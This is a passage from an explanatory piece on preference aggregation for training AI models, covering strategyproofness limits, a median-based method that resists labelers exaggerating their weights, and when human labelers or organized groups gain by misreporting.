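But strategyproofness also limits how well a model can serve its labelers. With k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: if no voter can ever gain by lying, the voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A model that follows one labeler may serve the others badly, and if it chooses between two fixed answers, both may be worthless.

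To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each labeler's weights with a margin of error, takes the median for each feature, and picks the model with the best worst-case result within those margins. Exaggerating a weight can shift the mean much more than the median. If five labelers give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the last labeler claims 100 instead, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 3.

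The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. For a model with d features and n comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), and it also depends on how well her comparisons cover the possible models. Quadrupling her comparisons halves this limit, but adding labelers does not lower it. The model's shortfall from the best average has two parts. One is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of labelers, and shrinks as labelers are added. The other is proportional to k√(d/n) and grows as labelers are added, so doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep this part constant.

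A behavior mix doesn't satisfy their assumption, because a larger share for one behavior leaves less for the others. Using the median also ignores minorities. In the health example, the median values are 1 for Cautious, 0.6 for Balanced and 0 for Frank, so the AI would always be cautious, and principal 3 would have an objection by itself.

### Whether lying still pays in a large population

In a large market for private goods, one buyer hardly affects the price, so she gains almost nothing by hiding what she wants. With a public good that people pay for, a large population makes lying more tempting. Suppose 1,000 households with Cat's preferences buy spray together at a Lindahl payment of 96 cents each. A household that claims to have no use for spray saves its 96 cents, and the group buys only 0.00004 tanks less. If every household does this, the group buys none, and each household loses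 a benefit worth $288.

With influence budgets, by contrast, a lie saves nothing and only changes the mix. Suppose 1,000 copies replace each principal in the health example and split its budget, and one copy of principal 1 claims that Balanced is worthless to her. The share of Cautious rises by about 0.0025. That is ten times the budget she moves herself, because a higher share of Cautious also leads the rule to shift the budgets of others who like it. Her utility still rises only from 0.667 to 0.668, so she may not think lying is worth the trouble.

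However, a small gain may be enough to motivate lying if lying is easy. Principal 1 had to choose its false report carefully to avoid eliminating the compromise, but a single copy has too little influence to do that, so it can simply report a value of zero for its second choice. If all the copies of principals 1 and 2 did this, the AI would give 2/3 Cautious and 1/3 Frank replies. The liars would be no better off than if everyone had been truthful, while the utility of principal 3's copies would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. No copy could fix this alone, because one truthful report would not bring Balanced back into the mix.

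Organized groups have a stronger incentive to misreport than individuals do. If a company or campaign persuaded all 1,000 copies of principal 1 to report a value of 0.25, each would gain 0.11, over a hundred times what one person could gain alone.
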